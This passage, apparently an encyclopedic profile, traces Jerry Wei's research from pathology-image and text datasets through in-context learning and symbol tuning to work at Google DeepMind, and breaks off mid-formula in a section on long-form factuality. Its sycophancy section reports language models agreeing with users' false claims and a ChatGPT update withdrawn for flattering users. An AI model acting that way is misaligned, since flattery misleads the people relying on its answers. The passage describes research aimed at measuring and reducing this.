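# Jerry Wei: a research career from medical imaging to Google and Anthropic

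## First research: medical images and text classification, 2019 to 2021

Jerry Wei is a machine learning researcher at the AI company Anthropic, where he works on defenses against the misuse of its models. He previously worked on language models at Google. He started publishing research in high school, and his papers from 2019 to 2021 deal with microscope images of the digestive tract and the classification of short texts. The dates below come from the résumé on his website.

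| Dates | Place | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Sep. 2021 – Dec. 2022 | Stanford University | Bachelor's student in computer science (unfinished) |
| Jun. – Sep. 2022 | Meta | Software engineering intern, Android Messenger |
| Nov. 2022 – Jul. 2023 | Google Brain | Student researcher, language model reasoning |
| Jul. 2023 – Apr. 2024 | Google DeepMind | Research engineer, Gemini post-training |
| Apr. 2024 – present | Anthropic | Member of technical staff, alignment science and safeguards research |

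Most of the early papers list Dartmouth College under Wei's name, but his résumé shows no Dartmouth degree or enrollment. Society for Science's *2021 Regeneron STS Scholars* (2021) lists him as a 17-year-old at Oakton High School in Virginia. He was one of 300 scholars chosen from 1,760 applications to the Regeneron Science Talent Search, a US research competition for high school seniors. His project has the same title as his 2019 paper on synthetic polyp images. The competition later chose 40 finalists, according to Society for Science's *Regeneron Science Talent Search 2021 Finalists* (2021), and Wei's résumé lists him as a semifinalist.

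Jerry Wei worked with a research group at Dartmouth. Saeed Hassanpour, who works on biomedical data science at the college, is the last author on all five medical papers below. Pathologists at the nearby Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, including Arief Suriawinata and Bing Ren, supplied the diagnoses. Jason Wei, then also at Dartmouth, is a co-author on six of the seven papers in this section.

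### Celiac disease and synthetic polyps

The earliest of the papers concerns celiac disease, which pathologists confirm by looking at biopsies of the small intestine under a microscope. In *Automated detection of celiac disease on duodenal biopsy slides*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2019) built a model that classifies slides as normal tissue, celiac disease or nonspecific duodenitis, a catch-all for other inflammation. (Jason Wei is the first author and Jerry Wei the second.) A scanned slide is far too large for an image network to process whole, so the team cut each slide into squares of 224 by 224 pixels and ran a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on every square. They discarded low-confidence predictions and usually gave the slide the most common label among the rest. But because duodenitis often covers only part of the tissue, they used that label whenever more than a quarter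 of the squares were classified as duodenitis.

On 212 slides not used in training, the network's AUC was above 95% for every class and 99.3% for celiac disease. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The system recognized 72 of the 74 celiac slides but only 49 of the 67 duodenitis slides. Wei and colleagues attributed the weak duodenitis result partly to a lack of examples, since only 64 of the 790 slides used to fit the network belonged to that class. All of the slides came from one hospital and one type of scanner, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere.

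*Generative Image Translation for Data Augmentation in Colorectal Histopathology Images* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2019), the first paper that Jerry Wei led, also addresses a shortage of training examples. Polyps are growths in the lining of the colon, and some kinds can turn into cancer. One precancerous kind, the sessile serrated adenoma, made up only 3.3% of the Dartmouth-Hitchcock image collection, while normal tissue was plentiful. Wei and colleagues tried to fill the gap with synthetic data, which means training examples produced by a program or a model rather than collected from the world.

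The team used CycleGAN, an existing method for turning images of one kind into images of another. It is a type of generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. CycleGAN also uses another network to rebuild the original image from the translated one, which helps preserve the overall structure and removes the need for matched before-and-after pairs. Normal tissue was a sensible starting point because adenomas grow out of it. The team made 9,054 synthetic images of each target polyp type from 9,054 images of normal tissue.

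They also added a filter, Path-Rank-Filter, to choose CycleGAN's training images. Pathologists label an image as a tubular adenoma whether it shows a little tubular structure or a lot, and the team suspected that images with more of it would be more useful for training. They trained a ResNet to distinguish normal tissue from the target polyp, ranked the real polyp images by the network's confidence, and trained CycleGAN on only the top fraction. To evaluate the output, they ran another classifier on the synthetic images. Without the filter, it classified 35.4% of the synthetic tubular adenomas as tubular adenomas. When CycleGAN was trained on only the top 1/32 of the real images, the share rose to 93.8%. For tubulovillous and villous adenomas, it rose from 32.7% to 86.1%.

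The filter did not help with sessile serrated adenomas, where the share varied between 21% and 44% with no clear trend. Wei and his co-authors suggest that this type does not range from weak to strong cases, since a single broad-based crypt (a pit in the tissue) defines it. The good results are also somewhat circular, because one classifier picked the training images and another scored the output. The score therefore partly measures how closely the synthetic images match what such networks already treat as typical.

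Human judges were a better check. Four gastrointestinal pathologists each looked at 200 images per polyp type, half real and half synthetic, for two types, and marked every image as real or fake. For each pathologist the team computed

z = (x − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200),

where x is the share of correct answers and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The square root comes to about 0.035. In a two-sided test at the 5% level z has to reach 1.96, so a pathologist needed to be right about 57% of the time, or on 114 of the 200 images. One of the four managed this for tubular adenomas and two of the four for sessile serrated adenomas.

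This is weaker evidence of realism than it may seem. A pathologist who missed the 57% mark was not necessarily guessing, since someone with a true accuracy of 55% would miss it about two times in three. Some of the pathologists said they got better at spotting fakes as they went along, and the synthetic serrated adenomas could be recognized by a faint mosaic pattern in their white areas.

The team tested whether the synthetic images improved a classifier by training a ResNet to separate sessile serrated adenomas from hyperplastic polyps, a harmless type that looks similar. Adding the CycleGAN images to the real ones raised the AUC by over 10%, to 89%, and helped more than adding images from two other generators. But the test set held 261 hyperplastic polyps and only 39 serrated adenomas. With so few positive cases, the sampling error on an AUC of 89% is about seven points either way, by a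 standard approximation. The comparison between classifiers is somewhat more reliable because they were all tested on the same images, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

When the only serrated adenomas in the training data were synthetic, the AUC dropped to 68%. Wei and colleagues had hoped it would match the AUC from training on real images. They concluded that individual synthetic images might pass as real, but that the set as a whole lacked something a real set has. A 2020 survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks in Digital Pathology*, notes the same gap between generated and real images. It also doubts that CycleGAN is the right architecture when the tissue's shape has to change, since one normal image could correspond to many different polyps. Wei and colleagues' paper nonetheless earned a spotlight presentation at the machine learning for health workshop of NeurIPS, one of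 the field's main conferences.

### Learning from disagreement

*Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2020) again used CycleGAN, but to turn easy images of hyperplastic polyps into harder ones of the same type. The extra images raised a classifier's AUC from 83.1% to 84.8%. The method assumes that serrated adenomas come in strong and weak cases, which contradicts the 2019 paper's explanation of why its filter failed.

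The next paper, *Learn like a Pathologist* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2020), measured an image's difficulty by how much pathologists disagreed about its label. Seven pathologists independently labeled 3,152 polyp images as hyperplastic or serrated. On average, any two of them agreed on 72.9% of the images, which is low for a choice between two labels. An image counted as very easy if all seven agreed, easy if six did, hard if five did, and very hard if only four did.

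They then applied curriculum learning, the idea that a network may do better if it trains on easy examples first. Training ran in four stages. The first used only the very easy images, and each later stage added the next level of difficulty while keeping the earlier images so that the network would not forget them. The table gives the AUC in percent on 977 test images after each stage and for three control schemes. Ordinary training, on all of the images at once, reached 83.7%.

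| Order of the images | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard, by agreement | 80.2 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 87.1 |
| Hard to easy, by agreement | 59.6 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Easy to hard, by one pathologist's ratings | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Random | 80.3 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 83.7 |

The random scheme is the most useful control because it used the same four stages but did about as well as ordinary training, so training in stages does not explain the gain by itself. Neither reversing the order nor using difficulty ratings from a single pathologist helped. In a separate experiment with only two levels of difficulty, agreement among pathologists also worked better than a classifier's own confidence, which *Difficulty Translation* had suggested as a substitute. But that version gained only 1.5 points, so the method seems to need many annotators to produce a larger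 gain.

Performance fell from 88.2% to 87.1% in the last stage, possibly because the very hard images added noise. If experts split four to three on an image, its label may be close to arbitrary, and a network that trains on it may learn that noise. The headline improvement of 4.5 points comes from a network that never trained on the very hard images. After all four stages, the improvement was 3.4 points.

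Wei and colleagues also compared the network with the pathologists using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). The pathologists averaged 0.450 with one another. At its best setting, the stage-three network reached 0.473 with them, compared with 0.384 for ordinary training. These scores don't establish that the network was better than the average pathologist, because it learned from the majority vote of these same seven people, which gave it an advantage in agreeing with them.

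In January 2021 the group released the images publicly. Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) named the dataset MHIST, for "minimalist histopathology", in *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*. Pathology datasets can run to terabytes, and the paper argues that researchers also need a small one for trying out ideas quickly, as biologists use fruit flies. MHIST takes up less than 400 megabytes, and a small ResNet trains on it in six minutes on one graphics card. Each image comes with its majority label and the level of agreement on that label.

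In the paper's own experiments, deeper networks did not do better. A ResNet with 152 layers had an AUC of 83.5%, against 84.5% for one with 18 layers. Leaving out the very hard images made almost no difference (85.1%). Pretraining helped much more. The network that scored 84.5% had started with random weights. When the team instead took a network that had already learned to recognize everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained it further on the polyp images, the AUC was 92.7%. Training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning. With just 100 polyp images per class, the fine-tuned network reached 83.7%, close to the 84.5% that the network without pretraining reached using the full set.

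The result is a little surprising because ImageNet contains no pathology slides. Wei and colleagues guess that pretraining mainly keeps a network from overfitting a small dataset. Pretraining is a routine step, yet its gain of 8.2 points is nearly twice the gain from the seven pathologists' ranking in the curriculum paper. That paper's baseline, 83.7%, is close to the result for the MHIST network with random weights, and it is unclear how much a curriculum would add for a network that starts from pretrained weights.

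All of these AUCs are probably too high because of how the team computed them. In both the curriculum and MHIST papers, they tested the network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and averaged the five best test scores from each run, over 20 runs in the first paper and 10 in the second. *Difficulty Translation* does the same. Researchers normally choose the stopping point on a separate validation set and then use the test set once. Selecting the best epochs by their test scores lets chance raise the reported result. This affects the comparisons less than the absolute numbers, since every scheme was scored the same way, but it favors schemes whose scores vary more from epoch to epoch.

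MHIST is still in regular use and has lasted better than the methods. *SCALE* (2026) uses it as its main dataset because several pathologists labeled each image, and *HistoTx* (2026), which describes a model that combines tissue images with gene-activity data, includes it among its tests. *Learn like a Pathologist* relies on one dataset and invites further work. A related idea appears in *Leveraging whole slide difficulty in Multiple Instance Learning to improve prostate cancer grading* (2026), which measures a slide's difficulty by the disagreement between an expert and a less expert pathologist.

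MHIST is still difficult. In the benchmark *THUNDER* (2025), four recent models pretrained on pathology images score between 75.8% and 83.7% on MHIST, and about 93% on a well-known set of lymph node images. These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so they are not directly comparable with the AUCs above. Part of the difficulty may come from the labels, since the seven pathologists matched their own majority vote only 83.2% of the time.

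### Newspaper sentences and pandemic questions

Wei's work on text in the same period was smaller in scale. *NewB* (Wei, 2020), his only paper here without co-authors, presents 264,000 sentences from articles about Donald Trump, 24,000 from each of eleven American news outlets. Five lean liberal, five lean conservative and one is neutral, according to the website Media Bias/Fact Check. People had labeled the sentences in earlier datasets as liberal or conservative, which is slow and subjective. Wei labeled each sentence with the name of its outlet, so nobody had to judge its politics, and trained classifiers to predict which outlet a sentence came from.

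Random guessing would be right 9% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, got 18.3%, and two kinds of neural network got 33.3% and 34.0%. Single sentences clearly carry a signal, but it is less clear that the signal is political rather than a matter of house style. The network often mistook New York Times sentences for Wall Street Journal ones, which Wei attributed to both papers writing short sentences. He also noted that Politico, one of the two easiest outlets to identify, had an unusually large vocabulary. The data was split randomly by sentence, not by article, so sentences from one story could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

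The second text dataset, COVID-Q, has 1,690 questions about the pandemic. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in May 2020 in *What Are People Asking About COVID-19?*. Jerry Wei's co-authors were Chengyu Huang of the International Monetary Fund and, at Dartmouth, Soroush Vosoughi and Jason Wei. His own affiliation on the paper is a company, ProtagoLabs. The team gathered questions from search engines, sites such as Quora, and the official pages of bodies like the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Jerry Wei wrote 249 of the 1,690 himself for testing. He sorted the questions into 15 categories, such as transmission and prevention, and grouped those that the same answer would satisfy. Jason Wei and an outside annotator then checked the groups.

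For the classification test, the team used BERT, an early language model from Google. Most language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, but BERT learned by filling in missing words. The team used BERT, without further training, to turn each question into numbers that capture something of its meaning. They then trained a separate, simpler classifier on those numbers, with 20 example questions per category. It got 52.2% of the real test questions right, and 58.1% after they enlarged the training set with slightly altered copies of the questions, a technique Jason Wei had published the year before. BERT was trained before the pandemic, and its vocabulary did not include the word "COVID".

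The more practical finding, which required no model, was that 54.2% of the question groups found in at least two unofficial sources had no answer on any of the official pages. The unanswered questions included whether the virus had mutated and whether case numbers were falling. Of the questions on the CDC's page, 44.6% matched none the team had found elsewhere.

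## Stanford and Google Brain: how language models learn from examples, 2021 to mid-2023

Wei joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in November 2022, after a summer internship at Meta and while still a student at Stanford. He stayed until July 2023 and led two papers there, both about in-context learning.

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. To sort film reviews, for instance, a user can type in a few labeled reviews followed by a new one, and the model supplies its label. This often works, but it is not obvious why. The model may learn from the examples which reviews go with which label, or it may only recognize the task as sentiment analysis and rely on what it had already learned about the words "positive" and "negative".

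The evidence was mixed when Wei took up the question. Sewon Min and colleagues had found in 2022 that models did almost as well when the examples in a prompt had random labels, which suggests that models mostly use the examples to recognize the task. Other researchers had trained small networks from scratch on simple numerical problems and found that these networks could run standard learning algorithms on the examples in a prompt.

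### Flipped labels and nonsense labels

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei et al., 2023) separated the two explanations by changing the labels. Jerry Wei was the first author, and Jason Wei, his co-author on most of the early papers, was the second. The others included Yi Tay, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma, a Stanford researcher then visiting Google. The table shows three versions of a short prompt from the paper. Each version gives the model two labeled phrases and a third to label, "a smile on your face".

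| | Normal | Flipped | Foo/bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "contains no wit" | Negative | Positive | Foo |
| "very good viewing" | Positive | Negative | Bar |
| Answer that fits the examples | Positive | Negative | Bar |
| Answer that fits the usual meaning of the labels | Positive | Positive | None |

In the normal version, "Positive" reveals little, because a model could reach that answer from the examples or from prior knowledge. In the flipped version, "Negative" means that the model followed the examples against the usual meaning of the word, and "Positive" means that it relied on prior knowledge instead. In the foo/bar version, the labels have no relevant meaning, so a model can answer "Bar" only by learning from the examples or guessing luckily. To rule out luck, the team used 100 test items from each of seven datasets, with 16 examples per label in most prompts. The tasks included sentiment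 analysis, hate speech detection and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

They tested five families of models. Google's PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. The other three families, all from OpenAI, were four GPT-3 models with roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters, five InstructGPT models and three Codex models. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the last two families.

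In the flipped-label test, the team flipped the labels of the examples but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should do worse than chance. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its usual answers would have given 9.7%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below 50%. In the Google blog post *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and Zhou (2023) attribute the drop to 22.5% to a Codex model, code-davinci-002, which does not match the paper.

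Wei and his co-authors concluded that overriding the usual meaning of labels is an "emergent" ability, meaning it appears only in large enough models. PaLM is the best evidence for this because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. The OpenAI models are weaker evidence. The largest GPT-3 model has almost three times as many parameters as PaLM-62B, yet its accuracy fell only to chance. The team classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the claim partly circular. The size of text-davinci-002 is unknown, so its training may explain its result as well as its size does.

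The foo/bar test gave similar results. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels became meaningless. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B scored around chance and PaLM-540B scored well above it. But on four of the seven datasets, including film reviews, even small models needed few examples to beat guessing, so size seems to matter mainly for harder tasks. Almost every model also did better with foo/bar labels than with flipped ones, by 74 points on film reviews for one mid-sized InstructGPT model.

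The team also tried a task without language. Each model was given lists of 16 numbers, labeled by whether a weighted sum passed a hidden threshold, and had to classify a new list. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. But with PaLM, size made little difference on shorter lists. The team acknowledges in an appendix that model size alone does not explain this ability.

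Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning makes models better at learning from examples, but strengthens their reliance on the usual meaning of labels even more. With foo/bar labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and nearly caught up with PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model followed the examples enough to fall below chance, although PaLM did.

### Symbol tuning

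*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tried to fix this. In ordinary instruction tuning, a model rarely needs the examples in a prompt, because the instruction and the labels already show what the task is. Symbol tuning removes the instructions and replaces the labels with arbitrary symbols. One prompt might pair bad reviews with "Foo" and good ones with "Bar", and another might use numbers. Because the symbols varied, memorizing them would not help, and the model had to learn from the examples which inputs went with each symbol. Zhou, Ma and Tay were again among the co-authors, and Quoc Le was the last author. Zhou and Le also worked on Wei's next paper, about sycophancy. The symbol tuning paper appeared at EMNLP 2023, a major conference on language processing.

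The team fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 public datasets, using about 30,000 symbols and between 2 and 10 examples per label. They then tested it with new symbols on 11 datasets that it had not seen in either round of fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning, grouped by what the prompt contained besides the examples. Random guessing would average 42.4%. "62B, longer" is a version of the 62-billion-parameter model that had trained on more text.

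| Model | Natural labels and instructions | Natural labels only | Instructions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62B, longer | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The large gains are in the two right-hand columns, where the labels are meaningless and the examples matter most. Extra training does not explain these gains, because when the team continued ordinary instruction tuning for the same number of steps, accuracy in those columns rose by at most 3.8 points. Symbol tuning also took little compute. Most of the benefit came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and 1,000 steps took 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

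Without natural labels, the symbol-tuned 8B model did about as well as the original 62B model, and the symbol-tuned 62B model did about as well as the original 540B one. The smaller models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points higher, but with at most 1,100 test questions, the sampling error on each average is about three points either way. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a roughly tenfold reduction in the computing needed to run a model.

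Symbol tuning also helped with algorithmic tasks, even though its training data contained none. In one set of tasks, the model had to work out a rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as removing the last element. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 37.4% for the 8B model, but only from 69.5% to 73.1% for the 540B model. On a second set, which used rules for strings of zeros and ones, the 8B model gained 15.3 points and the 540B model 4.7. The scores on this second set are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests a test of about 85 questions. If so, the 540B model gained only four correct answers. In the blog post *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei and Zhou (2023) give the improvements as 18.2% and 15.3% without mentioning that the largest model gained far less.

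For the flipped-label test, the team changed the scoring by flipping the labels of the test questions too, so a high score now meant that the model followed the examples. Before symbol tuning, the Flan-PaLM models scored between 20.7% and 27.3%, which means they mostly stuck to the labels' usual meanings. Afterward they scored between 53.0% and 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. They clearly followed the flipped labels on a few datasets, but the team noted that the average was not significantly better than chance. Symbol tuning seems to have reduced the models' reliance on the usual meanings more than it taught them to reverse those meanings.

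The paper reports several other limits:

- The 8B model lost 6 to 7 points when the labels were meaningful. The authors suspect that it overfitted and began to treat every label as arbitrary.
- The method needs a fixed set of labels, so the training data covers only classification.
- The data includes no chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, because it was unclear how to replace those steps with symbols. The 8B model got significantly worse at one set of difficult tasks when prompted to reason this way, and the authors could not explain why.
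- The 540B model started to lose accuracy after 1,000 steps, which may mean that larger models need more varied data.

### Later tests

Researchers still use the flipped-label test, though newer models have replaced PaLM, GPT-3 and Codex. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran it on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On the film reviews that Wei's team had also used, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90.4% to 47.4%, about chance, when it was given eight flipped examples. The model no longer followed the labels' usual meaning, but it did not follow the flipped meaning either. This supports the 2023 claim that small models cannot override their prior knowledge, but Llama's accuracy fell by 43 points, while the results of most small models in 2023 stayed flat.

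In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that the same Llama model does learn rearranged sentiment labels when given far more than eight examples. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with about 1.3 billion parameters can learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt. Wei and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when models of every size partly followed flipped labels on one dataset, where the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The size at which a model can override its prior knowledge therefore seems to depend on the task and the length of the prompt.

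Two other papers qualify the finding that models can follow flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that accuracy on flipped labels rises well above chance but then levels off, and that models remain less certain of their answers than with normal labels. It also confirms that arbitrary labels are easier to learn than flipped ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theory of why size matters, in which small models concentrate on the most important features of the input, while large ones cover more features and are therefore more easily distracted by noise. On this account, following wrong labels is partly a weakness. Wei and his co-authors had been more enthusiastic, calling the ability to learn arbitrary labels "true symbolic reasoning".

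Even small models are influenced by labels, because they take their list of possible answers from the examples. Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on simple choices such as dog or cat. When all eight examples had the same label and the correct answer was the other label, accuracy was 12% or lower. In another test, Liu labeled the examples with a random mix of five nonsense words. The four models in this test put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". These findings are compatible with the 2023 results, because Wei's flipped prompts always contained both of the usual labels.

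Models now appear both to recognize tasks and to learn them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between the words of a prompt. They found that some heads help the model recognize which task it faces and others steer it toward the right label.

One direct successor to symbol tuning, *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025), applies it to models that take speech as input, with labels such as "alpha" and "beta", and credits Wei's paper for the idea. For ordinary classification, though, better models now do almost as well without it. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, on the same eleven datasets used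 to test symbol tuning. With plain prompting, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 82.5%, about the same as Flan-PaLM-540B before symbol tuning (82.2%) and slightly below it afterward (84.4%). The comparison is rough because the number of examples and the test questions differed.

Bornschein and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning a model on each task separately, with examples in the prompt. The 27-billion-parameter model reached 86.4%, and even one with 2 billion parameters reached 84.3%. But this method requires labeled data and training for every new task, whereas a symbol-tuned model needs only a new prompt.

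## Google DeepMind: sycophancy and factual accuracy, mid-2023 to April 2024

As a research engineer at Google DeepMind, Wei worked on post-training for Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Post-training happens after a model has learned to predict text, and includes fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Wei led two papers in this period, one on models that agree with users who are wrong and one on measuring errors in long answers. He was also the fifth author of *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), which tests models on questions whose answers change over time. He was the second author of a review, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

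### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that it grew with size in Anthropic's models, up to 52 billion parameters, and that training on human ratings did not reduce it. Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PaLM and Flan-PaLM, at sizes up to 540 billion parameters, in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (August 2023), which Wei's résumé lists as a preprint. All four of his co-authors, Da Huang, Yifeng Lu, Zhou and Le, had worked with him on symbol tuning.

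The first test used three sets of questions from Perez's group, on language research, philosophy and politics. Each prompt has a short biography that reveals the user's view, followed by a question and a choice of answers. Since these questions have no correct answer, the team counted how often the model picked the answer that matched the user's view. Without the biographies, the models showed no strong preference for those answers, so the biographies seem to explain the agreement.

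Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from PaLM-8B to PaLM-62B and by another 10.0% from PaLM-62B to PaLM-540B. Instruction tuning also raised it, by 26.0% for the 8B model. Wei and his co-authors suspected that instruction data does not teach a model to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions. They had no firm explanation for the effect of size, but suggested in a footnote that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's view.

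The second test used plainly false claims. The team took all 2,500 sums of two numbers from 1 to 50 and multiplied each correct result by a random factor between 100,000 and a million, producing claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest disagreed with these claims almost every time. But when the team added a user who introduced himself as a professor of mathematics and agreed with the claim, all the models tended to agree with it too.

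Wei and colleagues conclude that the models agreed with the user even though they knew the sums were wrong. That is plausible, but the test is one-sided, because "disagree" is always the right answer. In preliminary trials, the models could not reliably recognize correct sums as correct, even with no opinion in the prompt. Their near-perfect scores on false sums may therefore partly reflect a tendency to reject sums in general. Wei and colleagues explain the failures on correct sums by suggesting that it is harder to confirm that 49 + 48 is 97 than to see that it is not two million.

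### Separating truth from opinion

To reduce sycophancy, the team fine-tuned the models on synthetic data in which the user's opinion gives no information about whether a claim is true, so the model has to judge the claim itself. They started from 17 public datasets with labeled examples. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can turn that into a true claim (the sentence is positive) or a false one (it is not positive). The program then adds an invented user who agrees or disagrees with the claim. In one example, a 69-year-old Stanford professor with a PhD in linguistics denies that "this movie is great" is positive, and the correct response is still to agree with the claim that it is.

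This only works if the model can tell whether the claim is true. Otherwise the correct answers look random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. The team therefore tested each model on 100,000 examples with the opinions removed and dropped the ones it got wrong, so each model trained on a different subset. Flan-PaLM-62B behaved erratically on the addition test after training on unfiltered data but scored almost perfectly after training on filtered data.

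Fine-tuning took 1,000 steps and about as much computing as symbol tuning. The team mixed in one part of ordinary instruction data for every five parts of the new data so that the models would keep their other skills. Scores on two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changed by no more than 1.6%.

On the addition test, the larger models became almost perfect whether or not the user endorsed the false sum. The smallest one, Flan-PaLM-8B, got worse and agreed with every false sum. It may have passed the filter largely by lucky guesses, which would make the filter useless for that model. The gains were smaller on the opinion questions, where agreement with the user fell by 4.7% to 10.0%. The 8B model's 8.8% reduction undid less than half of what instruction tuning had added. After about 1,000 steps of training, the models slowly became more sycophantic again.

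It is unclear how far the fix generalizes. The training data contained no arithmetic or political questions, so some of what the models learned did carry over to new subjects. But the training prompts had the same multiple-choice layout as the tests, and the improvement was largest on the two tests whose prompts most resembled the training template. The authors present the result as evidence for the general approach and do not expect this dataset to eliminate every kind of sycophancy. They also noticed in early trials that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, were not very sycophantic on such questions, possibly because of further fine-tuning or instructions the companies had added to the prompt.

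In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. In an explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The review by Liu and colleagues had already cited evidence that people, and the reward models trained on their preferences, sometimes prefer sycophantic answers. Instruction tuning, the cause that Wei's team identified, is therefore only one of several.

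OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Anthropic figures that Willison quoted in May 2026 show sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A classifier identified the sycophancy, and neither company was testing Wei's method. Still, both cases suggest that a good score on multiple-choice questions is little evidence of how a model behaves in open conversation, where it can flatter users by praising a bad idea without stating anything false.

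### LongFact and SAFE

Wei's other paper from this period, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and later that year at NeurIPS. Long-form factuality means how accurate and complete the facts in a model's long answer are. The bibliography page *Jerry Wei* on dblp lists eleven authors, with Chengrun Yang, Xinying Song and Yifeng Lu directly after Wei, and Da Huang among the rest. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, also names Song as a co-lead for factuality in the company's chatbot app and Lu as a co-lead for the app's research on images and other media.

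A long answer is harder to grade than a short one because it may contain a hundred claims, some right and some wrong, and no answer key covers them all. The paper offers a set of prompts, LongFact, and an automatic checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). According to the news site DailyAI, the team used GPT-4 to generate LongFact's 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Huang and Chen (2024) explain in *FactAlign* that each prompt also asks for as many details and examples as possible.

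SAFE improves on FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a biography into facts and checks them against Wikipedia. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe both methods and give an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. SAFE would handle it as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts. One of them is "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford".
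2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense by itself, here by replacing "the film" with *The Devil's Advocate*.
3. It checks whether the fact is relevant to the question and sets it aside if not.
4. It writes a Google query, reads the results and repeats this, by default five times per fact.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

The original version of SAFE used GPT-3.5, a cheap model that was already dated in 2024. Wei's team compared SAFE with human raters on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72% of them, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times, and it cost about one-twentieth as much as the raters. The team then used SAFE to test 13 models from four families on LongFact and found that larger models generally made fewer errors.

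### Scoring a long answer

The simplest score is precision, the share of an answer's facts that are supported. But a model can get perfect precision by stating one safe fact and stopping. The paper therefore also measures recall, which requires a decision about how many facts a user wants. That number is K. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported facts, then, in the form that *VERISCORE* (2024) takes over from SAFE,

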